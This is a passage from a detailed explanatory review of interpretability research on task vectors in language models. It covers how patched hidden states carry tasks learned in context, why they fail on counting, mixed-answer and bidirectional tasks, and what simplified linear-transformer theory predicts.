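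Some tasks in the survey are well suited to a wider test. In the parts-of-speech task, a researcher could take the state at "We" in a labelled example, where the model is about to open a bracket, and insert it after the first word of a new sentence. If the model then labelled that word correctly, the missing part of the task would be in the answer, as Tikhonov and colleagues suppose. The example and the new sentence would have to begin with different parts of speech, so that a copied label would be wrong.

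A change to the car records would separate the explanations more sharply. Suppose the fields had meaningless names:

> {"a":"gray","b":"Vancouver","c":"AMG GT"}

Only the examples would then show that "a" stands for the colour. If the state from the colon after "a" still led the language model to the colour of a new car, that state would have to carry something learned from the examples. The researcher could also add the arrow's state at each of the three colons. If that state produced the colour after "a", the city after "b" and the car's model after "c", a single vector would contain all three subtasks, and the original experiment would have failed because of where and how often the researchers inserted it.

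## Several different tasks in one answer

The comma experiment is part of a larger study of when a task vector forms in a prompt and how much of the answer it covers. Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main tests on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Of the 30 tasks they assembled, 14 have one-item answers, such as a capital, an antonym or the one colour in a short list. Ten have longer answers, such as three antonyms or a reversed list. The other six have mixed answers, in which each item needs a different task.

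### States that identify a task and states that perform it

In these prompts, each query follows "Q:" and each answer follows "A:". Each example has five formatting tokens: "Q", a colon, a line break, "A", and a second colon, which is the separator.

Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the task from the hidden state at each of these tokens. They also patched each state into the same token of a zero-shot prompt to see whether the model would perform the task. The classifiers were accurate at nearly every formatting token, but patching worked reliably only at the colon before the answer. A state that can make the model perform the task in another run therefore appears at that colon, fades, and appears again at the same point in the next example. Li and colleagues call these representations "just-in-time".

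A classifier can easily score high because a prompt contains many clues to its task. If all the queries are countries, the classifier only has to detect countries. Li and colleagues therefore separately compared nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as reversing a list and choosing its last word. Even then, a classifier could tell some tasks apart by the length of the list or the answer.

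In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also trained classifiers only on the tokens where patching had failed, then tested them on the colon before the answer. The classifiers were right 75% of the time for list operations, compared with about 6% for guessing, and every time for other tasks. So the information that identifies a task is much the same at both kinds of token, and the colon must also contain something that makes the model act on that information.

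A patch at "Q" could also fail because of its position, since later tokens would have to get the task from that position. To check this, Li and colleagues inserted states from the other formatting tokens at the colon before the answer. States from the colon after "Q" then restored some accuracy, though how much varied with the task and the model. The researchers also inserted the state from the colon before the answer at other tokens, which worked at several positions in Qwen3 models. This suggests that those positions normally lack a task vector, since inserting one there works.

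In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. They call a representation "inert" if a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it. Their prompts described a random walk over a grid in which an arbitrary word stood for each square. After enough steps, words from neighbouring squares had similar hidden states, so the models had encoded the layout. The prompts then gave examples of a rule such as "two squares down", followed by a new word. On a grid of 16 squares, the models got only about 40% right. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, so they could learn the rule but made little use of the grid they had encoded.

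### From no examples to 32

To see how the single vector develops, Li and colleagues extracted it from prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples and patched it into zero-shot prompts. For 12 of the 14 simple tasks, vectors from longer prompts gave higher accuracy. The model's own accuracy also rose with more examples, and the ratio between the two accuracies stayed fairly stable.

One hidden state can therefore condense evidence from many examples. But all 12 tasks are familiar ones, such as giving an antonym or picking the last word of a list, and none requires the model to learn an arbitrary rule like the length threshold.

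In Gemma 3, vectors from different prompts for the same task also tended to become more alike as the number of examples grew. In some Qwen3 models they became more varied, so vectors can improve without becoming more alike.

The two exceptions both involve counting:

> snake, gold, indigo → two

Here the model counts the colours, and in the other task it counts fruit. The models got much better at both tasks with more examples, but the vector did not improve. A vector taken from a prompt with 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in all three Gemma models. Even that may overstate what the vector holds, since guessing among "one", "two" and "three" would be right about a third of the time.

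The same two tasks failed in Qwen3, as did translating English to French and choosing the first of five words. The last two don't involve counting, and a single vector worked well for both kinds of task in LLaMA 7B, so some failures depend on the model as much as on the task.

### Why counting might fail

Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep a running total. The vector may leave this process out, inserting the vector may not be enough to start it, or the overwriting may erase something the model needs.

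The vector worked for some closely related tasks: giving the position of the colour in a list ("monkey, oryx, white → third"), picking out the colour, and giving the length of a word ("negotiate → 9"). So the trouble with counting can't simply be recognising colours or answering with a number. Unlike these tasks, counting requires an answer that depends on every item in the list.

Other experiments suggest that models do much of this work before the final token. Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled a model's attention heads that select matching items at the end of a prompt, then tested it on questions it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 22.5% when the model had to pick out an item, but only to 89.8% when it had to count items. So counting relies much less on selecting items at the last token.

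Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found a running count in the hidden states of the list items. In Qwen2.5 7B, setting the last item's state to zero lowered the probability of the right number by 0.95 on average, while doing the same to the question after the list lowered it by only 0.03. When they copied the states of the last few items of one list over those of the first few items of another, the next item in the second list continued the count from the first.

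A count can also be readable at the prompt's final token without controlling the answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on long strings of identical items. A linear readout recovered the count from the final token, but changing the state there along the readout's direction almost never changed the answer. Shifting the states at all the item positions along the same direction changed the answer in three of the six models.

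These results suggest a problem of timing, as in the car experiment. With examples, the model can keep a running count of the colours as it reads "snake, gold, indigo". In the zero-shot prompt, the patch is applied only after the list, when the model may have counted all the items but not the colours.

If timing is the cause, the vector should work better at the colon after "Q", before the list begins. If it still fails there, it is more likely that the vector lacks the instruction to count or that the model can't act on it.

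### Longer answers and mixed answers

For longer answers, Li and colleagues inserted one vector at the colon before the answer and let the model write the rest. They scored each item separately. Overall accuracy was much lower than for one-item answers, and on many tasks it fell from each item to the next. How far the vector's effect lasted depended on the task:

| Task | Example | Effect of one vector |
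|---|---|---|
| Three antonyms | fall, everybody, intact → rise, nobody, broken | Extends past the first item but fades |
| Reverse a list | donut, sad, who → who, sad, donut | Extends past the first item |
| First, middle and last of five | dolphin, beyond, curtain, pillow, intuitive → dolphin, curtain, intuitive | First item only |
| Antonym, capital, French | upper, Greece, artists → lower, Athens, artistes | Strong for the first item, then collapses |

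They measured the decline only on queries that the model had answered entirely correctly when given eight examples, so the later items were within its ability. But some decline would be expected even if the vector covered the whole answer, because an early mistake can spoil what follows. If the model got each item right 80% of the time when everything before it was right, and never otherwise, accuracy would be 80% on the first item, 64% on the second and 51% on the third.

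Compounding errors could explain a gradual decline like this, but not the mixed answers, where the model often gets the first item right and then fails on the second. All the models showed this pattern, and Li and colleagues conclude that the vector covers only the first subtask.

The vector from a mixed prompt still differs from the vector for its first subtask alone. When Li and colleagues plotted the vectors, those for plain antonyms were sometimes separate from those for antonyms at the start of a mixed answer, although both produce antonyms. The state at the colon may therefore encode that more subtasks follow, or it may just reflect the different words in the prompt. Either way, it isn't enough to make the model carry out the later subtasks.

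Li and colleagues also tested function vectors in Qwen3, choosing a separate set of attention heads for each task. These vectors also worked mainly at the colon before the answer and covered only a limited part of a mixed answer. A function vector is added to the existing state, so overwriting can't be the only reason later subtasks are lost. The researchers could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3, and they suspect the vectors were too weak relative to Gemma's hidden states, which grow larger in later layers.

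### What the commas carry

If the vector at the colon covers only the first subtask, the model must get the later ones from somewhere else, and the comma experiment points to the commas. These are each model's accuracies with the state from a matching comma inserted, averaged over the mixed tasks:

| Model | Next item after the patched comma | Any remaining items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.5% | 0.2% |
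| Gemma 3 12B | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.8% | 1.6% |

A comma's state has an effect as short-lived as the colon's. It often produces the next item but almost never any item after that. Compounding errors are again too small to explain this, since Gemma 3 4B gets the next item right almost half the time.

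Patching the commas doesn't fully restore accuracy, even for the next item. Li and colleagues suggest that a later subtask needs both the comma and the colon, and patching the two together would test this. If accuracy rose well above the level reached by patching the comma alone, the model would be combining information from two places, and no single vector would be enough even for one subtask.

A state at a comma might also hold the model's progress through the answer, which is different from a subtask. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found such a record in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text. They showed it a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside every heart. The model listed the letters from left to right, separated by commas.

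They then copied the state at a comma, from a run in which the model had written one letter, to the colon of a run in which it had written none. The requested shapes differed between the two runs, and the answers had no letters in common, but the first answer came from the same panel in both. When they copied the state at layer 20, the model skipped the first answer in the second run and gave the next one in 91% of cases. The state marked the place in the image up to which the list was complete, and a further test showed that it didn't represent the number of letters written.

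The experiment used images and a direct question, so it doesn't show that commas work this way when a model learns a task from examples. But the result makes it more plausible that replacing a comma's state with the colon's removes a record of progress, and that the state from a matching comma would restore it. The comparison therefore can't distinguish "now give a capital" from "now do the second item".

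This objection doesn't apply when the vector is inserted only at the colon before the answer. The model then writes the first item and the comma itself, so it can track its progress, but it still fails on the second item. This test has the same weakness as the car experiment, because information from the patched token can reach later tokens only at higher layers. If the patch is at layer 29, for example, the comma can't use it before layer 30, which may be too late to work out a new subtask. Gandikota and colleagues make the same point about progress through a list. A state passed from one answer to the next would soon run out of layers, so the model has to work out its position from the text again at each step.

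When the prompt contains examples, the model can use them directly at each comma, starting in the early layers. It then has little need for a single vector that carries the whole task through the answer.

Training may also lead models to handle the tasks one at a time. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) compares arithmetic models that write a result one digit at a time with models that write it as a single token. In the digit-by-digit models, a linear classifier at the equals sign could recover only the first digit to be written. The single-token models had to compute the whole result by that point, and their hidden states reflected this. A language model is also trained to predict the next token, so training may do little to make it prepare a French translation before it has written the antonym and the capital. However, large language models do sometimes plan ahead,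 so this is only a possible explanation and may not hold in every case.

### Why length alone does not decide

A single vector works better for reversing a list of three words than for a mixed answer with the same number of items. Li and colleagues explain this by proposing that models split a task into independent parts where they can and form a vector for one part at a time. A mixed answer can be split this way because its parts, such as an antonym and a capital, are unrelated, whereas reversing a list is a single operation on all its words.

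The words the model has already written may also help it finish the answer. Once it has produced "who, sad" from "donut, sad, who", the pattern is clear and only one word is left. Similarly, when the model has to write three antonyms, "rise" next to "fall" is in effect an example of the task. The vector may only need to start the answer correctly, after which the model can continue from its own text.

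In an answer that mixes tasks, the words already written suggest the wrong next word. After "lower", the obvious continuation is another antonym, but "Greece" doesn't have one, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the model should now name a capital. A similar problem arises when the task is to choose the first, middle and last of five words. Starting with "dolphin" would also fit copying the whole list, so the model may well write the second word, "beyond", instead of the middle one, "curtain".

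A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the model a zero-shot prompt and the correct first item, such as "fall, everybody, intact → rise,", without the vector. If the model continues with "nobody, broken" as often as it does with the vector, the vector need not influence anything beyond the first item. If adding the vector still helps with the first item in place, it must carry something that the text doesn't supply.

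Shifting a list offers a more specific test:

> agreeable, flamingo, short, around, jovial → flamingo, short, around, jovial, agreeable

After "flamingo", the model can copy the list in order until it reaches "jovial". It doesn't have to apply the rule that the first word goes at the end until then. If one vector were guiding the whole answer, accuracy on the last item should be about the same as on the items before it. If the model were mostly continuing from its own text, accuracy should drop sharply on the last item.

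### One token, one layer and tidy tasks

Li and colleagues mostly changed one token at one layer, and they say their conclusions depend on how reliable this method is. The model could spread a task over several layers at the same colon token, and a single-layer patch would then miss part of it. The researchers suggest repeating the tests with methods that patch many layers at once. For the counting tasks in particular, a low score doesn't establish that the model never forms a single representation of the task.

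The search for the best layer was also coarse. The researchers tried every third layer in Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and every sixth in the 27B model. They chose the layer that worked best on prompts with eight examples and used it for prompts of all other lengths. In an earlier check on some of the tasks, they let the layer vary and got very similar results.

Scoring required an exact match, so a reasonable synonym counted as wrong. This lowers the measured accuracy for antonyms and translation, but the same rule applies whether the model is given the vector or examples, and it is unlikely to explain why accuracy collapses after the first item of a mixed answer.

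The tasks were simple, and their parts were unusually easy to separate. In "lower, Athens, artistes", every comma marks the end of one subtask and the start of another, so there is an obvious place for the model to form the next vector and for researchers to look for it. In an ordinary paragraph, a model may have to translate, summarise and keep to a certain tone within the same sentence. Li and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to such text, where a single subtask is hard to define.

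## Two-step tasks whose middle step is never written

Some tasks have two parts but only one written word, so there is no comma at which the model could move from one part to the next:

> hot → Cold, early → Late, fast →

The answer here is "Slow", a capitalised antonym. Yang and colleagues argue that models learn and carry out such steps one after the other, from lower layers to higher ones. They call this an "internal chain-of-thought", after the practice of having a model write out its reasoning. They tested 15 tasks of four kinds on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with five examples per prompt.

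| Steps | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall something, then change its form | fast → Slow |
| Pick an item from a list, then recall something about it | artistic, captain, bring → creative |
| Pick an item from a list, then change its form | spicy, cowardly, hoop → h |
| Recall something, then translate it | Cenepa River → Pérou |

### Hiding the examples partway through

To find out when the model picks up each step, Yang and colleagues hid the examples from a chosen layer onward:

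1. Let the model process the full prompt normally up to some layer.
2. From that layer on, block all attention to the examples. The remaining layers can use only what has already reached the query and the last arrow.
3. Record whether the answer is "slow" (only the antonym step), "Fast" (only the capital letter) or "Slow" (both).
4. Repeat with the block starting one layer later, until it covers only the last layer.

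When the block started within a certain range of layers, the model often gave a partial answer such as "slow". When the block started later still, partial answers became rarer and full answers such as "Slow" became more common, so the two curves cross in an X. If the model learned the whole task at once, it would go straight from useless answers to full ones as the block moved later.

The antonym rule therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt before the capitalisation rule does. But both could still end up in the same hidden state, since the state at the arrow keeps what earlier layers put there. Lower case is also the usual form of a word, so a half-finished vector for "antonym, capitalised" would produce "slow" too. Similarly, in the task "France → paris", the partial answer "Paris" is the usual spelling.

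Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 69 prompts from TRACE, a benchmark of complicated instructions. They hid only the extra requirements, not the main request. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores for following the required format rose sharply when the block started between layers 17 and 20, while scores for content and tone rose more gradually. This extends the finding about depth to more realistic requests, though not to learning from examples.

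### Reading "slow" before "Slow"

Yang and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see when the model applies the rules, whereas the masking test concerns when it learns them. The logit lens converts the state at the last token into a ranking of words after every layer. They scored each possible answer by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top word, 1/2 for the second and so on. The intermediate answer scored highest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later.

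With "slow" and "Slow", there may be a simpler explanation. The two words probably have similar representations in the model's output vocabulary, so a state moving towards "Slow" would also raise the rank of "slow". Translation is a better test because the intermediate word is in another language.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, applied the logit lens to a wider set of two-step tasks, mainly in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the model had to give a word's antonym in Spanish, as in "bogus → auténtico", the English "authentic" was clearly visible in the middle layers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even when the model got the year right and could do each step separately. Of the cases they analysed, 82% showed either a strong sign of the intermediate answer or almost none.

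They also tested whether the intermediate answer affects the output. They took a state from a run that translated the antonym of a different word into German and copied it into a run that translated into Spanish. The score for the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95. The score for the other word's antonym in Spanish rose by 0.20, so the copied state must have held that antonym, which the later layers then translated. The German score for that antonym rose by 0.24, so the state also held either the German answer or the task of translating into German. One state can therefore contain both an intermediate result and something about the next step.

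The directors' names could be missing because the logit lens can't detect them in the form the model uses. But Khandelwal and Pavlick found that intermediate answers were less visible in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's representation gives a result close to the final answer's representation. They suggest that the model has learned some of these relations as a single step. A task that a person would describe as two steps may therefore need only one vector, because the model never performs the steps separately.

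### One average, tested on each step

A visible intermediate answer doesn't show that each step has a reusable vector. Yang and colleagues tested for this with cross-task patching, which inserts the state averaged over 100 compound prompts into zero-shot prompts for each step alone. They tried every layer and called the share recovered at the best layer the strength of the subtask vector.

These are the results for six tasks in Llama-3.1-8B:

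| Compound task | Strength on the first step | Strength on the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Country's capital, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last item, then country's capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Pick the adjective, then antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last item, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The twelve figures average 0.66, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the vectors transfer "to a significant degree". The average over all 15 tasks is 0.60 for this model, 0.57 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 for Mistral-7B.

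These averages obscure a large difference between the two steps of each task. In all 15 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B has a strength of at least 0.88 on one step and at most 0.49 on the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that which step is weaker may depend on the type of task, or that the second step may depend too much on the result of the first to work alone.

For tasks like "France → paris", averages taken at a single position help with both steps to some extent, so the two steps don't need separate positions in the prompt. But the researchers chose the best layer separately for each step. If the two scores came from different layers, say 12 and 18, there would be two states at the same token, each holding one rule. If they came from the same layer, one state would hold both rules. The reported strengths fit either possibility.

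### What a vector for the whole task would score

Another problem with the test is that a perfect vector for the compound task would fail on both steps. Suppose the averaged state held the whole task of "antonym, then capitalise", and the model followed it perfectly. Given "fast", the model would write "Slow", but the correct answer is "slow" for the plain antonym and "Fast" for plain capitalisation.

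If the antonym test counts a capital letter as an error, the 0.92 for antonyms must come from a layer where the state makes the model give the opposite without capitalising it. This agrees with the masking result and is probably the best evidence in the study for a separate first-step vector. The next two strongest cases are Llama-3.2-3B at 0.87 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.83, but Mistral-7B reaches only 0.26.

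For list tasks, a vector for the whole task would score quite differently. If the task is "last item, then first letter" and the prompt contains only the word "hoop", the model would write "h", which is correct for the second step. Given a full list ending in "hoop", it would also write "h", but the correct answer for the first step alone is "hoop". The vector should therefore score high on the second step and low on the first. The actual scores are 1.01 on the second step and 0.29 on the first.

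All six list tasks show the same pattern, so their results don't require separate vectors for the two steps. Capitalisation shows the difference most clearly. In Llama-3.1-8B, its strength is 0.99 when the examples capitalise the last item of a list, but 0.24 when they capitalise an antonym. The antonym rule would spoil the answer even if the vector for the antonym task contained the capitalisation rule, so the low score doesn't show that the capitalisation rule is missing.

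Scoring the compound answer as well would help distinguish these cases. If the patched model wrote "slow" when the state came from a middle layer and "Slow" when it came from a later one, the vector would have changed from representing the first step to representing the whole task.

### Adding one task vector to another

Todd and colleagues did score compound answers, using function vectors. In their experiment, the model sees a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and has to answer with the capital of the last country. They extracted one function vector from prompts for this compound task. They also tried to build the same vector out of three simpler ones:

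v(last capital) = v(last item) + v(first capital) − v(first item)

The second vector on the right gives the capital of the first country. Adding "last item" and subtracting "first item" should change which country the model uses without changing the rest of the task. The subtraction also removes one copy of whatever the vectors share, such as the list format.

The table gives accuracy in GPT-J and Llama 2 70B for several tasks that start by picking the last item.

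| Second step | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, compound vector | GPT-J, built vector | Llama 2, ten examples | Llama 2, compound vector | Llama 2, built vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
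| French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In Llama 2 70B, a single compound vector is enough for both steps in several of these tasks. With country capitals, it does better than a prompt with ten examples. This is more direct evidence than cross-task patching, because a correct answer requires the model to pick the right item and transform it. But a function vector combines outputs from different layers, so its success doesn't show that the model normally holds both steps in one state.

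The built vector often matches or beats the compound one. With it, GPT-J names the last country's capital correctly 60% of the time, nearly twice its accuracy with examples. But in Llama 2 13B, the built vector scores only 37% on the same task, compared with 73% for the compound vector. The built vector fails on the French task in all three models, even though the two Llama models do that task well from examples.

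Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works when one mechanism finds a word in the prompt and another transforms it. That would explain why picking an item can be combined with changing it, but not why capitals combine better than French translations. GPT-J and Llama 2 70B also differ so much on past tenses that the choice of steps can't be the only factor.

*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) trains vectors to make the model perform a task. It adds a trained antonym vector to a trained English-to-French vector at the same layer, so that the model should give a French antonym. The paper describes the sum as "competitive", though a vector trained on ten examples of the compound task does better. Since training can find vectors that the model would never form by itself, this result is evidence about what the later layers can use.

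Adding two task vectors gives the same sum in either order, so the sum alone can't distinguish "add 10, then double," which turns 699 into 1,418, from "double, then add 10," which turns it into 1,408. Something else would have to determine the order, such as the layers at which the model can carry out each operation. The list tasks avoid this problem because picking the last country and finding its capital gives the same answer as finding every capital and picking the last.

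### Combining colour, shape and position

Addition also works in some models that take both images and text. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, extracted vectors for single attributes, such as colour and shape, and added them to get a vector for a pair. In the prompts they quote, the text after the image is a description such as "cube" or "red cube", and the answer is "yes" or "no". The "red cube" task has two conditions but no sequence of steps, because checking the colour doesn't require the result of checking the shape.

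In IDEFICS-8B, the model with the strongest results, they tested all ten pairs of five attributes on computer-generated scenes. Average accuracy was 73.5% with three examples, 68.5% with a vector taken from prompts for the pair, and 66.5% with the sum of two attribute vectors. The sum did almost as well as the vector for the pair, while sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors averaged 38.6%. Individual results varied widely, however. For shape and colour, the sum scored 76%, with a standard deviation of 34 points over only three runs.

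They then tried four combinations of three attributes:

| Attributes | Vector from the full task | Sum of three vectors | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, size, material | 86% | 96% | 58% |
| Shape, colour, size | 87% | 90% | 56% |
| Shape, material, position | 57% | 62% | 43% |
| Shape, colour, position | 77% | 52% | 37% |

Both low-scoring sums involve position. Position may be harder to combine with the other attributes because it depends on the rest of the scene, whereas they belong to one object. If half the right answers are "yes", 52% is no better than guessing. It is then also puzzling that most random sums score below 50%, since vectors from yes-or-no tasks should at least convey the form of the answer.

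The sums also resemble the full-task vectors they are meant to replace. In IDEFICS-8B, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.74 to 0.83 at the layers tested. For random sums it was 0.62 to 0.71, so much of the resemblance comes from features that all these tasks share. Seven of the ten attention heads that mattered most were the same for the sum and the full-task vector. Addition worked less well in the other two models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, the full-task vector scored 73% on shape and colour, and the sum scored 50%.

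### Doing both tasks or either one

The sums above are meant to make the model do both tasks in one answer. A prompt can also mix examples of different tasks without ever combining them:

> France → Paris, Japan → Asia, Germany →

Now "Berlin" and "Europe" would both be reasonable answers, but the model can give only one. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested such prompts on GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B, with 20 examples of each task in random order. The models often gave substantial probability to the answers for two or more tasks. In one prompt, the examples gave the answers to addition problems in numerals, English, French or Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave one of the four right answers a probability of 52% and each of the others between 11% and 22%.

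Models don't always divide probability between tasks in proportion to the number of examples of each. When the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or capitalise its name, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital even though each task had the same number of examples. A small GPT-2 model trained on prompts with one task each followed the proportions more closely. With equal numbers of examples from two tasks, it gave each answer a probability of about 50%.

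Xiong and colleagues then extracted task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B. On a two-dimensional plot, these vectors fell between the vectors for the separate tasks, at positions that reflected the proportion of examples from each task. This would be expected if, as Wang and colleagues found, a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its examples. But Xiong and colleagues chose the axes to separate the tasks, so the plot could hide other differences between a mixed vector and an average.

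Patching is a stronger test. Xiong and colleagues inserted weighted averages of two tasks' vectors,

λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

and varied λ from 0 to 1. The model gave probability to both tasks' answers, as it does with mixed examples. However, more of the probability went to irrelevant outputs, and the split followed λ less closely than it follows the proportions in a real prompt. They conclude that averaging can produce the effect but doesn't fully explain it.

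The model might also use only the likelier task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tests this by replacing the part of a hidden state that represents the tasks with random mixtures. In three experiments, the outputs followed the mixture. A model that treats the likeliest task as certain predicted these outputs only when one task dominated.

None of this shows that a model can apply two rules in sequence. A state halfway between "name the capital" and "name the continent" represents a choice between two answers, while the state for "fast → Slow" must lead to a word that satisfies both rules. Yet the vectors in the two cases can be very similar. When λ is one half, the average (v₁ + v₂) / 2 points in the same direction as the sum v₁ + v₂ and is half as long.

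Whether the model does both tasks or only one must depend on the strength of the vector or on how the later layers respond to that pair of tasks. An answer cannot be both a capital city and a continent, but it can be an antonym written with a capital letter. Adding the same combined vector at several strengths, for both kinds of pair, would help separate these explanations. The answers would have to be short, because Xiong and colleagues found that a model given a mixed prompt tends to settle on one task after writing the first token.

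## What theory and small trained models say one vector can hold

Simplified models can help show why a single vector fails on some tasks. Researchers can work out mathematically what a vector contains, or train a small model on data they fully control.

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) take the mathematical approach and propose that a task vector acts like a single example. If a vector comes from a prompt with ten pairs of antonyms, patching it into a new prompt should have about the same effect as putting one pair, blended from all ten, before the query. In the 2025 version, the blend is a weighted sum of the original examples. In the ICLR version, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe it more loosely, as one example distilled from the others.

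### A transformer simple enough to analyse

In the simplified setting, an input x is a list of d numbers, and the task is to compute the output y = Wx, where W is a d × d matrix. Every prompt uses a new random W, so the model can't rely on facts from training. The model sees n input-output pairs and must predict Wx for a new input x.

The model is a linear transformer. It has attention layers but no networks that process each token separately, and it uses raw attention scores without rescaling them to sum to 1. Earlier work had shown that one such layer can perform a step of gradient descent, which fits W through repeated small corrections. If W starts at zero, the first step gives an estimate proportional to YXᵀ, where the columns of X are the example inputs and the columns of Y are their outputs.

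Dong and colleagues gave each example three tokens: the input, a blank that stands for the arrow, and the output. They then analysed the loss, which is the model's average error, and looked for weights at which its slope is zero, as it is at a minimum. They found a family of solutions that work like this:

1. The first layer joins each input to its output.
2. The same layer stores a weighted sum of all the examples at each arrow.
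3. The later layers perform gradient descent, and the sums at the arrows count as extra examples.

A point with zero slope isn't always the best solution, but the models they trained ended up with much the same structure.

Models trained with and without arrow tokens had almost the same error, so the vectors at the arrows did not make these models more accurate. Dong and colleagues show that the vectors become useful if training randomly deletes tokens, because the vectors preserve information from the missing examples. Language models often train without such deletions. The researchers suggest that other disturbances in training have the same effect, but they don't prove it.

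### Why one blended example is not enough

Suppose an experimenter patches one of these vectors into a prompt that contains only a query. The model now has one example to learn from, and its estimate of the task is

W′ = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

β is a list of n weights, one for each original example. Xβ is the weighted sum of the example inputs, and Yβ is the weighted sum of their outputs. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a d × d matrix. W′ is the model's estimate of W, leaving out a constant factor.

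The model's answer to a query x is then

W′x = Yβ × (Xβ · x)

The part in brackets is a single number, so the answer to any query is a multiple of Yβ. A matrix with this property has rank one.

This rules out, for example, the task of swapping two coordinates. Suppose the examples are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). If the weights are ½ and ½, the blended input and the blended output are both (½, ½). For the query (1, 0), the number in brackets is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, so the answer is ½ × (½, ½) = (¼, ¼) instead of the correct (0, 1).

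| What the model has | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples, kept separate | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| One vector with weights ½ and ½ | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |
| One vector with weights 1 and 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The two separate examples give the right answer to both queries. The evenly weighted vector gives the same answer to both, and the vector in the last row omits the second example. No other weights would work, because a single vector's answers are both multiples of Yβ, and the correct answers, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are not multiples of each other.

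### Tasks that run in both directions

The coordinate swap belongs to a wider class that Dong and colleagues call bijection tasks. These combine a task with its inverse:

> a → A, B → b, c → C, D →

The right answer is "d". Each input has only one right answer, unlike in prompts that mix capitals with continents.

The researchers prove that a rank-one matrix can turn x into y and y back into x only if y = x or y = −x. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie along one direction, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must give x again, so c is 1 or −1.

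They then tested bijection tasks in LLaMA 7B, using prompts with ten examples:

| Pair of tasks | Vector, first direction | Vector, reverse | Examples, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ↔ upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English ↔ French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English ↔ Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| Present ↔ "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
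| Present ↔ past tense | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular ↔ plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |

A vector that held only "write in upper case" would get about half of the mixed queries right, so the score of 55% suggests that the vector carries almost nothing about when to switch. In the other rows, half of the vector's one-way accuracy is 38–48%, and its scores on mixed queries are 33–51%. For past tenses, the model itself gets only 52% from ten examples, which leaves little for a vector to recover. Letter case is the clearest result because the model has perfect accuracy when it sees the examples.

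One vector did work for copying letters (98%) and worked fairly well for antonyms (73%, compared with 83% with examples in the prompt). Dong and colleagues match copying to y = x and antonyms to y = −x, the two exceptions in their proof.

That match is weaker than it looks because the proof concerns a single pair. A rank-one matrix can copy one letter, but it can't copy all 26 unless their representations lie along one line. Taken literally, the formula also rules out most ordinary tasks. The answers for Germany and Brazil would have to be multiples of the same Yβ, yet a language model can name both capitals with a single vector. The language model presumably gets the different answers from relations it learned in training, and the simplified model has no equivalent.

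Another, simpler explanation for the exceptions is that one vector may be able to hold a single familiar instruction but not a choice between two, whatever the rank of any matrix. "Copy this" and "give the opposite" are the same instruction in both directions, but to switch letter case or translate both ways, the model has to use the query to choose between two instructions. Scoring the two directions separately would show whether the vector holds only one of them or mixes the two.

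### One vector compared with one example

Dong and colleagues also tested 33 tasks in Pythia 12B, again taking each vector from a prompt with ten examples. The table gives average accuracy for each family of tasks.

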